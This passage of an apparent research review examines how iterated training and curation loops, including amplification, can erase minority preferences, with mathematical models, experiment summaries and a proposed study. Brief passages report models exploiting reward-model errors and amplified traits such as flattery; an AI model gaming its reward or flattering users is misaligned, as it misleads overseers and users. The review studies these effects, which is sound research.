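which gives b = 18.5%. B is already down to about 21% after five rounds and then barely moves. With two candidates per pick it settles at 25%. A fresh-data share of 5% would leave B at about 6%, and a share of 50% would leave it at 32%. Fresh data at these levels prevents B from disappearing but does not restore the original split, because each round's picks still push the model towards A.

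General guarantees need much more fresh data than this. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, prove that a loop with K candidates settles at a single endpoint, whatever its starting point, if

fresh-data share > (K − 1)/K

That means more than 50% with two candidates, 75% with four and 90% with ten. Ferbach and colleagues need the same share for a weaker result, that the model stays within a fixed distance of the reference distribution.

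The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. In the two-answer example with two candidates, the loop settles at 25% from any starting point with only 20% fresh data. For an unlimited number of candidates, Zhao and colleagues use a different proof to find that any positive share of fresh data is enough if the starting model gives the highest-scoring answers some probability and no answer's weight is close to zero. They say it is an open question what happens below the threshold when the number of candidates is limited.

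Fresh data also makes the result less sensitive to small errors in the scores. Without it, a 51/49 vote eventually removes whichever option is behind. If 20% of the data comes from the same divided people, B ends up at 45% when it loses 51/49 and at 55% when it wins by the same margin.

Ferbach and colleagues tested these predictions on a generator of small images in ten classes, including planes, cats and ships. A classifier replaced the human raters. Each round, the generator produced 50,000 images and trained on 2,500 of them, selected using a score from the classifier. When the score was the classifier's confidence that an image showed a plane, planes came to dominate within ten rounds. In another test, the score was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it thought most likely. This score was not meant to favour any class, but the class proportions still grew more uneven each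 round, apparently because the classifier was surer about some classes than others. When two thirds of each round's data were real photographs, the proportions stayed roughly equal and the average score still rose before levelling off.

The second test is more worrying for a minority view. If people who hold B express it less clearly, a score for clarity or confidence could gradually remove B even if nobody prefers A.

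### Raters who disagree with each other

So far one set of scores has described all the raters. Zhao and colleagues let raters differ by adding random noise to each candidate's score. They prove that, with many candidates, the loop depends only on an average weight for each answer:

average weight of an answer = e^score × average of e^noise

The loop therefore behaves as if one average person made every choice, and it still converges to the answers with the highest average weight. Disagreement averages out because the noise is drawn separately for each candidate, as if a different person had scored each one. In reality, one person usually looks at all the candidates, and someone who likes one version of B probably likes the others.

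#### Two opposed groups

The following calculation uses Ferbach and colleagues' choice rule but does not appear in any of these papers. Suppose sixty people favour A and forty favour B, and each person gives their favourite answer w times the weight of the other. For each pick, a person drawn at random chooses from many candidates. The next model trains directly on all the picks, with no pooled reward fitted first.

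Take w = 3, so that a person who sees one A and one B chooses their favourite 75% of the time. If B's current share is b, then

- a member of the majority picks B with probability b / (3(1 − b) + b)
- a member of the minority picks B with probability 3b / ((1 − b) + 3b)

At b = 40% these probabilities are 18% and 67%. Weighted 60/40, they average 37.6%, so B loses a little ground. At b = 30% they are 12.5% and 56.25%, which average exactly 30%, and the loop stops moving. It settles at 70/30 from any starting point that includes both answers. For other values of w, B settles at

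(0.4w − 0.6) / (w − 1)

This is positive only if w is greater than 1.5, the ratio of the majority to the minority (60 to 40). When B is rare, each member of the majority reduces B's share to 1/w of its current level, and each member of the minority multiplies it by w. On average, B's share is therefore multiplied by 0.6/w + 0.4w, which is above 1 only when w is above 1.5. B's share settles at 35% when w = 5 and approaches 40% as preferences get stronger. Small minorities need very strong preferences to survive. A group of 10% would need w above 9, and a group of 1% would need w above 99.

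If developers pooled the preferences of the same hundred people, B would gradually disappear. With w = 3, 55% of their choices between one A and one B would favour A (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25). A reward model fitted to those choices would multiply the odds of A by 55/45 every round, leaving B at about 8% after ten rounds and 1% after twenty. The average weights of Zhao and colleagues give the same ratio, with 2.2 for A (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1) and 1.8 for B (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3).

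The number of candidates matters far more here than it did with a pooled reward:

| Candidates per pick | B settles at, if w = 3 | B settles at, if people always pick their favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 20% |
| 4 | 10% | 32% |
| Many | 30% | 40% |

With two candidates, B always disappears, even if none of the forty people in the minority would willingly choose A. A member of the minority who sees two As has to pick A, and when the candidates differ, only the overall vote between A and B counts. Most preference data consists of comparisons between two responses. Recording who made each comparison would not prevent this loss if the loop trains directly on the winners.

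*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) studies the same kind of loop with several competing rewards instead of one. Its experiments compare the two cases and vary how far apart the rewards are to look for an abrupt change in the outcome. The threshold at w = 1.5 is a simple example of such a change.

### Two curators in sequence

If the picks are divided between groups, both answers can survive because the training data combines the groups' choices. The result is different if both groups have to approve every output.

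Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, analyse a loop with two curators, the model's owner and the public. The owner selects outputs to train on. The public then selects from the new model's outputs, for example by sharing them, and these join the pool of data. They describe three possible results:

- If the owner and the public have the same favourite answers, the model ends up giving only those.
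- If their favourites partly overlap, only the overlap survives.
- If their favourites do not overlap, the owner's survive, and the public's preferences decide which of them remain.

They also present an impossibility theorem for two curators with different favourites. According to the theorem, no repeated curation of this type can, at the same time, keep some of what each curator alone likes best, give both curators equal influence, and reach a result that does not depend on the starting model.

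The claim about owners and the public is weaker than it looks. In the update that Falahati and colleagues analyse, the next model equals the distribution left by the owner's selection, so the public's choices don't affect it. Ferbach and colleagues' theorem implies that this loop would keep all the owner's favourites, whatever the public thought. In the simulations, however, the public's picks were added to the training data.

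If both selections did shape the next model, their effects would multiply. Suppose the owner gives A three times the weight of B, and the public gives B twice the weight of A. With many candidates at each stage, every round multiplies the odds of A by 3/2, and B eventually disappears. If the public's preference were stronger than the owner's, A would disappear instead, even though the owner chooses first. With the original weights, if the owner and the public each made half the picks, B would settle at 25%.

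The impossibility theorem also applies to fewer loops than its wording suggests. If the two opposed groups are equal in size and people choose from many candidates, the loop settles at 50/50 from any starting point that includes both answers, and the groups have equal influence. This loop therefore has all three properties, even though each person's pick follows the same choice rule. The conflict between the properties comes from filtering in sequence and does not apply to every loop in which people curate outputs.

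Effects also multiply in Vojnović's groups of models. When the scores are fixed and every model's influence eventually reaches every other, all the models usually end up giving the answer with the highest weighted sum of scores, which need not be the majority's. In one of his examples, a model with a quarter of the influence scores its favourite 6 points above another answer, while two models that share the remaining three quarters score that other answer 1 point higher. The single model's favourite wins, because 0.25 × 6 is more than 0.75 × 1. A strongly held minority view can therefore replace the majority's, but the group still ends up with only one answer.

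Models can also affect each other by training on each other's outputs, as the two models in the 2018 amplification design do. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) show in *When and How Human Curation Backfires* that more human curation may then have the opposite of its intended effect. In one of their simulations, which had two strongly connected models with different goals, increasing the share of human-curated data for the first model improved its own score but lowered the second model's. They prove that the pair settles at a stable point if both train on enough real data, but this does not ensure that either model represents a minority well.

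### Preferences that follow the model

All these results assume that people's preferences stay the same. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption, citing evidence that biased writing assistants shift their users' opinions. In its analysis, people pick from the model's outputs, the next model trains on the picks, and people's preferences then move part of the way towards what the new model produces.

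In a simplified version with two answers, suppose the share of people who prefer B moves a tenth of the way towards B's share of the model's answers after each round, and the pooled reward follows the new vote. With many candidates, B's share of the model's answers falls to 4% after five rounds, compared with 8% if preferences stay fixed. After ten rounds it is 0.015%, compared with 1.1%. By then, the share of people who prefer B has fallen to 18%.

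This makes the loss harder to detect. A developer who surveyed people again after ten rounds would find an 82/18 split and might conclude that the model had been close to public opinion all along. Fresh data collected that late would also protect B much less, so the date of the human data matters as well as its share.

Wei and colleagues prove that, without fresh data, any single answer can become permanent if the model and its users both start close enough to it. The model then gives only that answer and people come to prefer it, which the researchers call "winner lock-in". With a large enough share of fresh data, the loop reaches the same endpoint from any starting point.

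Guaranteeing this takes an impractically large share of fresh data. At the settings of Wei and colleagues' main experiments, curated outputs would have to make up less than one ten-billionth of the training data. They acknowledge that their constants describe the worst case, and the experiments needed far less fresh data. When simulated users initially preferred planes, the share of planes in an image generator's output rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds without fresh data. It levelled off at around 50% when half of each round's data was fresh, and all ten classes stayed close to equal when 90% was fresh.

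These experiments are better evidence about curation than about changing preferences. The simulated users moved only 1% of the way towards the model each round, and Wei and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the lack of fresh data, not to the change in users. Faster-moving preferences slowed the narrowing at first, because the users initially favoured planes much more than the model did, and its varied output diluted their preference. Changing preferences should speed up the loss of B only once the model's answers are more one-sided than people's opinions.

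Wei and colleagues also give a version with several groups of users. If preferences stayed fixed, its update would match the one used above for two opposed groups. They leave open whether the groups' preferences would converge or stay apart when the model influences all of them.

### Asking people again every round

Consulting people in every round may not protect minorities. In the first calculation, the hundred people voted 60/40 in every round and nobody changed their mind, but B still fell to 1.1% after ten rounds.

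The starting model already matched the vote, so a loop that aimed to reproduce people's preferences would have stopped there. But a pooled score records only that A beats B by 0.41, not how often the model should give each answer. As long as the model still gives both answers, that gap keeps moving it towards A. When people only choose among the model's outputs, and the loop combines their choices into one score, consulting them more often does not protect the minority. A larger or more representative panel would not help either, because it would only measure the 60/40 vote more accurately.

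Fitting a new reward model each round also gets harder as B becomes rare, because people have fewer chances to say that they prefer it. Once B's share is 1.1%, only about 2% of random pairs contain one A and one B, so developers would need around 4,400 comparisons to get 100 such pairs. With fewer, the reward model has to extrapolate B's score from other questions.

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that retraining can also reinforce a reward model's mistakes. A model learns to produce poor outputs that the reward model overrates. Those outputs then dominate the data for the next reward model, and training on them can strengthen the original error. The paper is about low-quality answers, not minority opinions, but it is another case where new human feedback fails to correct a loop because the model determines what people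 judge.

The overseer H in the 2018 amplification design has more freedom than the people in these loops, because H writes the final answer and can include B even if X never suggests it. Answers that H writes independently act as fresh data. But most of the training data comes from the model that imitates H, and H may not think of B once X has stopped mentioning it.

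## In experiments, do the losses grow with each round?

In experiments, the losses grow in some loops and not in others. When each model simply learns from its predecessor's output, its tendencies often stay the same or fade. Tendencies grow more reliably when every round rewards the same one and starts from the previous round's model. Most of these experiments trained real models for several rounds, but the models were usually small, and the amplification step was at most a vote, a summary or a choice between outputs.

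### Passing a trait from model to model

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) They studied seven traits, including superstitious optimism, a mystical tone, flattery, and pessimism about NVIDIA shares. For each trait, they trained a first model on AI-written examples. Each model then answered open-ended questions or wrote documents, and they trained the next model on that output. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait in each model's output from 1 to 100. The researchers called a trait amplified if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the first model's.

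In the supervised part of the study, every round restarted from the original model, and the researchers did not select outputs or reintroduce human data. Amplification was rare and hard to reproduce. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model learned from 24 examples and later models from 30 or 40, but with two more initial examples it faded almost to nothing by the sixth round. In the document training, 12 of 270 runs amplified a trait. The researchers also repeated some of the chat runs that had amplified a trait, using new random seeds. The trait was amplified again in 43 of 170 repeats that kept the same first model, but in only 1 of 170 when the first model was retrained too.

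Larger datasets made traits last. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, the mystical tone held steady, and in some runs it lasted 20 rounds without growing.

Roe and colleagues find these results reassuring because they are worried about harmful traits. But when a minority view fades, it is being lost. The forty people who prefer B would want their preference to hold steady, and the steady result needed more data.

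Preference training gave different results. In each round of DPO, the preferred response came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original model, as if users always preferred the newer model. When each round continued from the previous model, superstitious optimism and the mystical tone grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately, and the tendency to give reckless advice barely grew. When each round restarted from the original model, the growth mostly stopped. The one exception was the combination of a large dataset and a constant learning rate, where the trait stopped growing only after the second round.

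### Why restarting helped

Suppose a model starts out split 50/50 between A and B, and one round of training multiplies the odds of A by 1.5, which gives 60/40. If the next round restarts from 50/50 and multiplies the odds by 1.5 again, the result is still 60/40. If it continues from 60/40, B falls to 31%, and to 12% after five rounds. In the continuing runs, Roe and colleagues also used each round's starting model as the reference model, so the penalty did not hold the model near the original model. Vojnović's analysis predicts steady growth in that case.

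Restarting is a weaker safeguard than this example suggests, because it relies on short rounds. The paper does not calculate the optimal solution for this kind of DPO, but it can be worked out. If the latest model is at 60/40, the original was at 50/50 and β is 0.1, training to the optimum would leave B at 1.7% with a restart and 1.1% without one. The experiments stopped far short of that, since in most runs each round used 40 to 160 pairs of responses and showed the model each pair once. The exception with a large dataset fits this explanation.

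Continuing from the last model was not enough to cause growth. When the researchers repeatedly trained one model on its own documents without restarting, they found no significant amplification. The DPO runs also constantly pushed the model away from the original model's responses.

The output did not always become less varied as a trait grew. Roe and colleagues estimated the effective number of plausible next words at each point in a response. In the runs that amplified superstitious optimism, this number rose at first. It fell sharply only in three runs where the text also became much less coherent. A developer who tracked only variety of wording could therefore miss a model's drift towards one outlook.

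These experiments measure how strongly a model's answers express a trait. They do not measure a minority share, which is how often the model gives one answer instead of another. No run started with a panel in which only some people had the trait.

### Political slant and gender gaps

The closest result to a shrinking minority share comes from an experiment on news writing. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 US news articles, a third each from outlets rated left, centre and right. They had the model continue passages from those articles, then trained the next model on the continuations. They repeated this for ten generations and used a classifier to label the political leaning of each article.

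The first fine-tuned model's articles were 53.7% right-leaning, and this share peaked at 67.6% in the sixth generation. Centre-leaning articles stayed at roughly 35%, which implies that left-leaning articles fell from a third of the human data to about a tenth of the first model's output, and to almost none by the sixth generation. About two thirds of that loss happened in the first round.

Before any fine-tuning, only about 5% of the articles GPT-2 wrote leaned left. Training on balanced human articles raised that share, and training on the model's own articles lowered it again.

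Nobody selected articles in this loop, but the model always wrote the most likely next word, which has an effect similar to selection. Wang and colleagues do not make clear whether each generation restarted from the original GPT-2. By the tenth generation the text was largely incoherent, so the classifier's labels are less reliable than in the early rounds.

Fresh data helped when it was balanced. With a random 10% of the human articles added to each round, right-leaning articles made up 41.9% of the tenth generation's output, a smaller share than in the first generation. Keeping all the earlier datasets gave a similar 42.7%. In a second version, the first model learned only from centre-rated articles. Centre-leaning output then rose from 72.9% to 88.2% over ten generations, even with 10% human articles in each round. Wang and colleagues count this as a failure of fresh data. But if the human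 articles all came from centre-rated outlets, the model was only moving closer to them, and they could not have protected views they didn't contain.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, compared restarting training each round with continuing it. They trained a small Qwen model on 27,752 human biographies, then on unfiltered biographies that the models wrote. After each round they tested how well the model identified people's professions and scored the gap between men and women.

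The gap score rose from 13.2 to 19.4 in five rounds when each round continued from the last model and every new biography began with 30 tokens (word pieces) of a human one. When the model was instead given three human biographies as examples, the score peaked at 18.8 in the second round and then fell back to 13.5. That recovery is not very encouraging, because overall accuracy had fallen from 80% to 72%. Even when each round restarted rather than continuing from the last model, the gap was still larger than that of a model trained only on human text.

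### When the model's leaning wins

Iterated learning theory predicts that repeated copying can favour what learners were already inclined to believe. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, using language models that learned from examples in their prompts. Each round used a fresh copy of the same model, so only the examples were passed on.

In one task, a model read 20 acronyms with their meanings and wrote 20 more for the next copy to read. The common English words among the acronyms started as a minority, but their share grew because the models tended to produce them. When 4 of the first 20 acronyms were common words, the share rose to 94% by the end. When only 2 were, it reached 44%. When the researchers started with 4 common words but passed on only uncommon acronyms, the share ended at 25%, so selection could limit this tendency.

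In a second task, models had to infer which objects switch on a light. Over successive rounds, their uncertainty about which of 243 possible rules was correct fell almost to zero. That is desirable when a puzzle has one correct rule. But Ren and colleagues warn that if a model slightly prefers one of two good answers, the loop can lose the other. They suggest stopping the loop early or adding examples of the second answer by hand.

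The researchers also ran a loop that changed the model's weights. Llama-2-7B wrote several responses to each prompt, a judge model picked the most and least helpful, and Llama was trained on the pair with DPO. Each update started from the previously updated model. Responses kept getting longer, and ended up much longer than those from ordinary RLHF. When the researchers told the judge to prefer concise answers, the growth slowed. The judge's criteria affected which tendency grew, even though no person had expressed a preference for length.

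Passing on more data each round weakens a model's bias but may not remove it. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), which applies the same theory to chains of fine-tuned models, reports that passing on 50,000 passages per round slows the growth of a bias but does not eliminate it.

### Self-improvement on problems with right answers

Researchers have run many more rounds on mathematics and programming, where a checker or a vote can replace an overseer. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, rewarded Qwen models for writing correct programs. In one long run, the share of problems the model solved on its first attempt rose from 25% to 81% within 50 training steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. Lin found the same rise and fall in chains of ten short training runs, each starting from the model the previous run produced. A penalty for departing from earlier weights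 did not prevent the fall.

Lin's explanation is that training first sharpens useful habits and then narrows the model around a few brittle ones. Lin also describes earlier work by Wu and others (2024), who found that repeated fine-tuning and DPO made models more accurate on the first attempt but their outputs less varied, a related pattern they called "self-improvement reversal". This is evidence that variety can shrink over several rounds of preference training, but many of the answers lost on these tasks may have been wrong.

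The questions in a loop can narrow as well as the answers. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, studied a scheme in which one model writes maths problems and another trains on its own majority answers to them. The scheme penalises problems that resemble others in the same batch. Repetition within batches fell, but the problems increasingly resembled those from earlier rounds and called for the same reasoning, and performance typically stalled or declined after three rounds. When Li and colleagues added a memory of past problems and mixed some of them back into the training data, performance kept improving for five rounds.

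An amplification loop has the same weakness if a model imitates how H chooses subquestions.

This scheme's method of selecting problems would harm divided opinions even more. It rewards the first model for problems on which the second model's answers split evenly, because an even split suggests the right level of difficulty. The second model then trains on the majority answer. If the problems were questions of opinion, the scheme would favor those with splits such as 60/40 and train the second model out of giving the minority answer.

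### Several models sharing their output

Using several models might preserve more variety than using one. Hodel and West (2025) tested this in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* with groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small models. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among the models in each group. In each of ten rounds, the models generated new text by searching for the most likely continuation of each passage. The researchers then pooled and shuffled the output, and continued training each model on an equal portion. The main experiment added no fresh data.

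Hodel and West measured how well the models predicted human-written text. A single model did best at first because it had the most data, but it deteriorated quickly. Over all ten rounds, groups of four models did best. The group of 16 started badly and improved. A single larger model deteriorated more than a single small one, so the advantage of a group grew with model size. Replacing 10% of the generated text with original text helped, but the number of models mattered more.

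A model that drops rare kinds of human text predicts that text badly, so the result is indirect evidence about minority views. But Hodel and West split the data at random, and from the second round every model trained on a shuffled sample of the same pool, so no model kept a distinct viewpoint. The experiment therefore didn't test what happens when the forty people have their own model and its data stays separate.

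### People and models influencing each other

When the overseers in a loop are real people, their views can change as well. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that people and language models may narrow each other's beliefs. A model learns what people think and repeats it to them. People take the repetition as independent support, become more confident, and pass that confidence back to the model.

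Their mathematical version has many people and one AI estimating an unknown number. Everyone keeps receiving fresh evidence of their own. Each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, and the AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁. With n people, the group settles on a wrong answer if

n × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, both weights need only be above 0.1. New evidence does not correct the group, because it accumulates at a steady rate while the double-counted confidence grows exponentially. The model covers factual errors, but the double counting would affect opinions too.

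Qiu and colleagues then simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1-Nano, using opinions from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy of the model acted as a trusted authority. In each round it summarised everyone's beliefs, and the simulated people read the summary and revised their own. They began in two camps on whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court. After 200 rounds they had gathered around one position.

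This simulation didn't change any model's weights, and the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority. Real people may keep minority views longer, since the minority sometimes grew in the Habermas Machine discussions.

Qiu and colleagues also studied real conversations with ChatGPT. The range of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after some GPT releases and stayed lower, but in other cases it increased over time. The drops fit the hypothesis, but a new version can also change who uses a chatbot and what they use it for.

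### What separates the loops

| Experiment | What the loop selects | Each round starts from | Human data in later rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and colleagues, supervised | Nothing | Original model | None | Traits mostly held or faded |
| Roe and colleagues, DPO | Latest model's responses over the original's | Previous model | None | Traits grew |
| Roe and colleagues, DPO with restarts | Latest model's responses over the original's | Original model | None | Traits mostly held |
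| Wang and colleagues | Most likely words | Unclear | Prompts; 10% of articles in some runs | Slant grew without the articles |
| Proskurina and colleagues | Nothing | Both tested | Openings or examples | Gender gap exceeded the human-data control |
| Ren and colleagues, acronyms | Nothing, or a chosen type | Fresh copy | None | Common words spread unless filtered out |
| Ren and colleagues, DPO | AI judge's favourites | Previous model | Prompts only | Responses lengthened |
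| Lin | Correct programs | Previous model | Problems and tests | Accuracy rose, then collapsed |
| Li and colleagues, original scheme | Evenly split problems, majority answers | Previous model | None | Problems repeated |
| Hodel and West | Most likely text | Previous model | Prompts; 10% of text in some runs | Single models deteriorated fastest |
| Qiu and colleagues, simulation | Nothing; a model summarises | Previous beliefs | None; all the people are simulated | Opinions converged |

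Restarting from the original model has opposite effects on two causes of narrowing. When a loop selects for the same property every round, restarting removes the accumulated effect of earlier rounds. But it also restores the original model's tendencies, which can shift the output in the same direction each time. That would explain why restarting mostly stopped the growth in Roe and colleagues' DPO experiments, while the acronym loop still drifted despite restarting every round.

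The strength of that pull depends on how much data each round passes on. A few dozen examples were often too few to preserve a trait in a restarted model, while several hundred were enough. Ferbach and colleagues' theorem does not account for this because it assumes that the next model learns the selected outputs perfectly.

The source of the fresh data matters as much as its amount. Adding balanced articles reduced GPT-2's slant, but adding centre-rated articles did not stop its output from becoming more centrist. In Qiu and colleagues' simulation, everyone's views re-entered the loop each round, but after the first round those views already reflected the authority's summary.

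### An experiment with a divided panel

None of these experiments starts with overseers who disagree, alternates amplification with distillation, and counts how often each new model gives the minority's answer. A fairly small experiment could do all three.

The experiment could use the two-option questions about everyday decisions from Dierking and colleagues' study. First, 100 people would each answer ten questions without help, and a small open model would train on all 1,000 answers. In each of the next five rounds, everyone would receive ten new questions. They could ask the model a few smaller questions before choosing an action and explaining why. Each new model would start from the previous one and train on that round's answers, with no vote or filter.

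A second loop would start from the same first model, but each later model would train only on answers sampled from its predecessor. If B's share fell by the same amount in both loops, copying would be the likely cause. If it fell further in the loop with people, the AI's help would be the main suspected cause of the difference.

After every round, the researchers would ask the model a few hundred unseen questions, 100 times each, and count the answers. They would also have it argue for each side, and record how often its replies to the panel mentioned the minority's reasons. A separate group of people who never used the model would answer the same questions at the beginning and end, to show whether opinion had shifted for other reasons.

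In theory, when a question starts at 60/40, the minority answer, B, should stay near 40% if people keep to their own judgments and the model copies them well. If the model's suggestions limit people as much as a choice between two of its drafts would, B should fall to about 19% after five rounds. Detecting that difference would not require a huge panel.

Researchers would need to repeat the whole experiment, because a new random seed often changed the results of Roe and colleagues. Three separate panels would provide 18,000 human answers, including the unaided ones. At Lambert's price of a dollar or more per human comparison, these would cost at least $18,000, and written explanations would cost more. With more money, researchers could add a loop that restarts each round and another in which 20% of the training data comes from unaided people.

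## When is a lost minority judgment an error corrected, and when is it a harm?

Suppose each of 101 copies of a model answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. If the copies vote, B wins only about 2% of the time. If the question is factual and A is correct, the vote raises accuracy from 60% to 98%. If A and B are instead the transit designs that two groups of riders want, the same vote almost always discards what 40% of people asked for. Whether losing B is a fault therefore depends on why people chose it. The evidence on that comes from mathematics, philosophical argument and studies of human judgments, not from running an amplification loop.

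### The case for one considered answer

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond but asks for the wrong one of two boxes, so giving him the box he asked for would not help him. Some minority answers probably rest on similar mistakes. A rider might prefer the tram only because they think it is cheaper than the metro, and would switch after seeing the budget. Keeping that rider's vote would preserve a mistake they would want corrected.

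Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would act only where those wishes agree. He says this is not a majority vote, because a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a slight, muddled one held by 60%. Where the AI cannot predict people's wishes, it should leave options open.

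In *implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano gives a more exact definition of one person's considered judgment. Suppose a machine J answers any question instantly. Let R[J] be the answers the person would give after spending a few days on each question with J's help. If R[J] = J, more thought of this kind would not change the answers, and J gives the person's considered judgment. Amplification aims at something similar, since each round lets the overseer think with the help of the previous round's model.

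A fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists, provided some of its answers can be random. It does not guarantee that there is only one, or that two people would end up with the same one. Christiano himself worries that a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction, and that a bad answer might persist because it persuades the person to keep repeating it.

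*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) also aims for the answers people would give if they had unlimited knowledge and time and their biases were pointed out. But it expects individuals and cultures to disagree even then. The argument therefore supports removing B only when the people who chose it would give it up on reflection, whereas a pooled reward with a small β removes B whether or not anyone would change their mind.

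### How much disagreement is carelessness?

One way to tell whether a lost minority judgment was an error is to ask the same people again. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of two studies, 82 participants took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the comparisons appeared repeatedly, with the patients and details in a different order.

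One comparison split people 63/37, close to the 60/40 example. On average, each participant gave their more common answer 86% of the time. If everyone had had a 63% chance of picking the first patient each time, that figure would have been about 65%. Most of the split therefore reflected lasting differences between people. On the three comparisons designed to be easy, participants gave the same answer at least 99% of the time.

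Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people and found that they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. These rates make it possible to estimate how much of a minority could consist of slips. If a share t of people really prefer B, and everyone gives the opposite of their real preference with probability e, then

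observed share of B = t(1 − e) + (1 − t)e

If the observed minority share is 40%, the real share is 39% at a slip rate of 6% and 33% at a slip rate of 20%. Slips inflate the minority's share because the majority has more people to make them, but at these rates they cannot produce a 60/40 split on their own. A slip rate of 10%, which is within this range, would produce a 10% minority even if everybody really preferred A. A voting step that removes a 10% view may therefore be removing only mistakes or the real view of one person in ten.

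The same pattern appears in a different task. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar pairs of AI answers were. They agreed with each other about meaning at a level of only 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Yet individuals were highly consistent with their own earlier ratings when they saw the same pair again after a long delay, in reverse order.

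### Why raters disagree about AI answers

The best-known evidence from preference data is *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which studied human comparisons of AI responses in two datasets, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000). Raters disagreed about which response was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving aside pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

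These rates include mistakes as well as real disagreement. If MultiPref's four raters per pair always agreed but each marked the wrong response 10% of the time, at least one would seem to dissent on 34% of pairs. Strong preferences in opposite directions are a better sign of real disagreement, and they occurred on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

The researchers also read samples of the disagreements and assigned causes. One disagreement could have several.

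| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Whether the model can do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes. The table supports this less strongly than it seems to, because it has no row for careless raters. The last row covers faults in the AI's response that some raters missed or minded less than others. If a rater clicked the wrong button on a pair that differed in length, the researchers could easily have attributed the disagreement to length. The study does show that there was a sensible reason to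 disagree about most divided pairs.

Most of those reasons are also about style. Someone who likes short answers loses little from a long default if the model will shorten its answers on request. The rows on safety and refusals are closer to the disagreements about values that a loop might erase.

Reward models trained on this data gave the winning response a similar lead whether raters agreed or disagreed, even when Zhang and colleagues trained the models on every rater's vote instead of the majority vote.

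### Stated reasons and second thoughts

A careless answer and a considered one look the same in a list of votes. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, separated them by collecting reasons. Four annotators read 500 short passages, each paired with a statement, and judged whether the passage supported the statement, contradicted it or did neither. They wrote a sentence explaining each label. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense, without seeing who had written it.

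On 38% of the items, at least one label lost the support of every annotator who had given it. Hidden mistakes were therefore common, but removing those labels still left some variety. The average number of different labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50. It fell to 1.28 when the other annotators' judgments were used to decide which labels to keep.

Whether a label counts as an error can depend on who judges it. In one item, the passage said that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for each advertising insert, and the statement said that inserts could cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction and later rejected their own explanation, but two of the other three accepted it. The items also came from a set on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the error rate is weak evidence about ordinary data.

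A loop that receives only sixty votes for A and forty for B will treat a mistake and a conviction identically. Further questions would help to separate them:

| Why someone chose B | Answer when asked again | Answer after reading other people's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| A slip of attention | Usually A | A |
| A mistake about the facts | B | A, if the reasons expose the mistake |
| A very weak preference | Sometimes A, sometimes B | Either |
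| Different values | B | B |

None of these tests is decisive. People may give in to a majority without being convinced, and they may change their minds for reasons other than reflection. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants considered fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on, which could mean that they had settled on what matters or that they were tired. The researchers ask, but don't answer, whether an AI should then follow the earlier answer, the later one, both or neither.

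### The case for keeping disagreement

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) argues that legitimate disagreement is worth preserving as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German). It uses "human label variation" for disagreement that reflects real ambiguity or different perspectives, as opposed to misread instructions and wrong clicks. Chatbots now influence many people's decisions and political beliefs, so collapsing varied judgments into a single label exposes many people to an artificial consensus.

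They would still correct Fred, because they want clearer instructions and better training to reduce errors. Yudkowsky does not want an AI to force agreement where people would continue to disagree. The two sides differ more about what to do before anybody knows whether a disagreement comes from error or would continue.

Supporters of a considered answer worry about preserving prejudice and confusion that people would disown on reflection. They also have a strong case when the minority behaviour is dangerous, since nobody wants to preserve a proportional share of the rare failures that Christiano's voting scheme was meant to remove.

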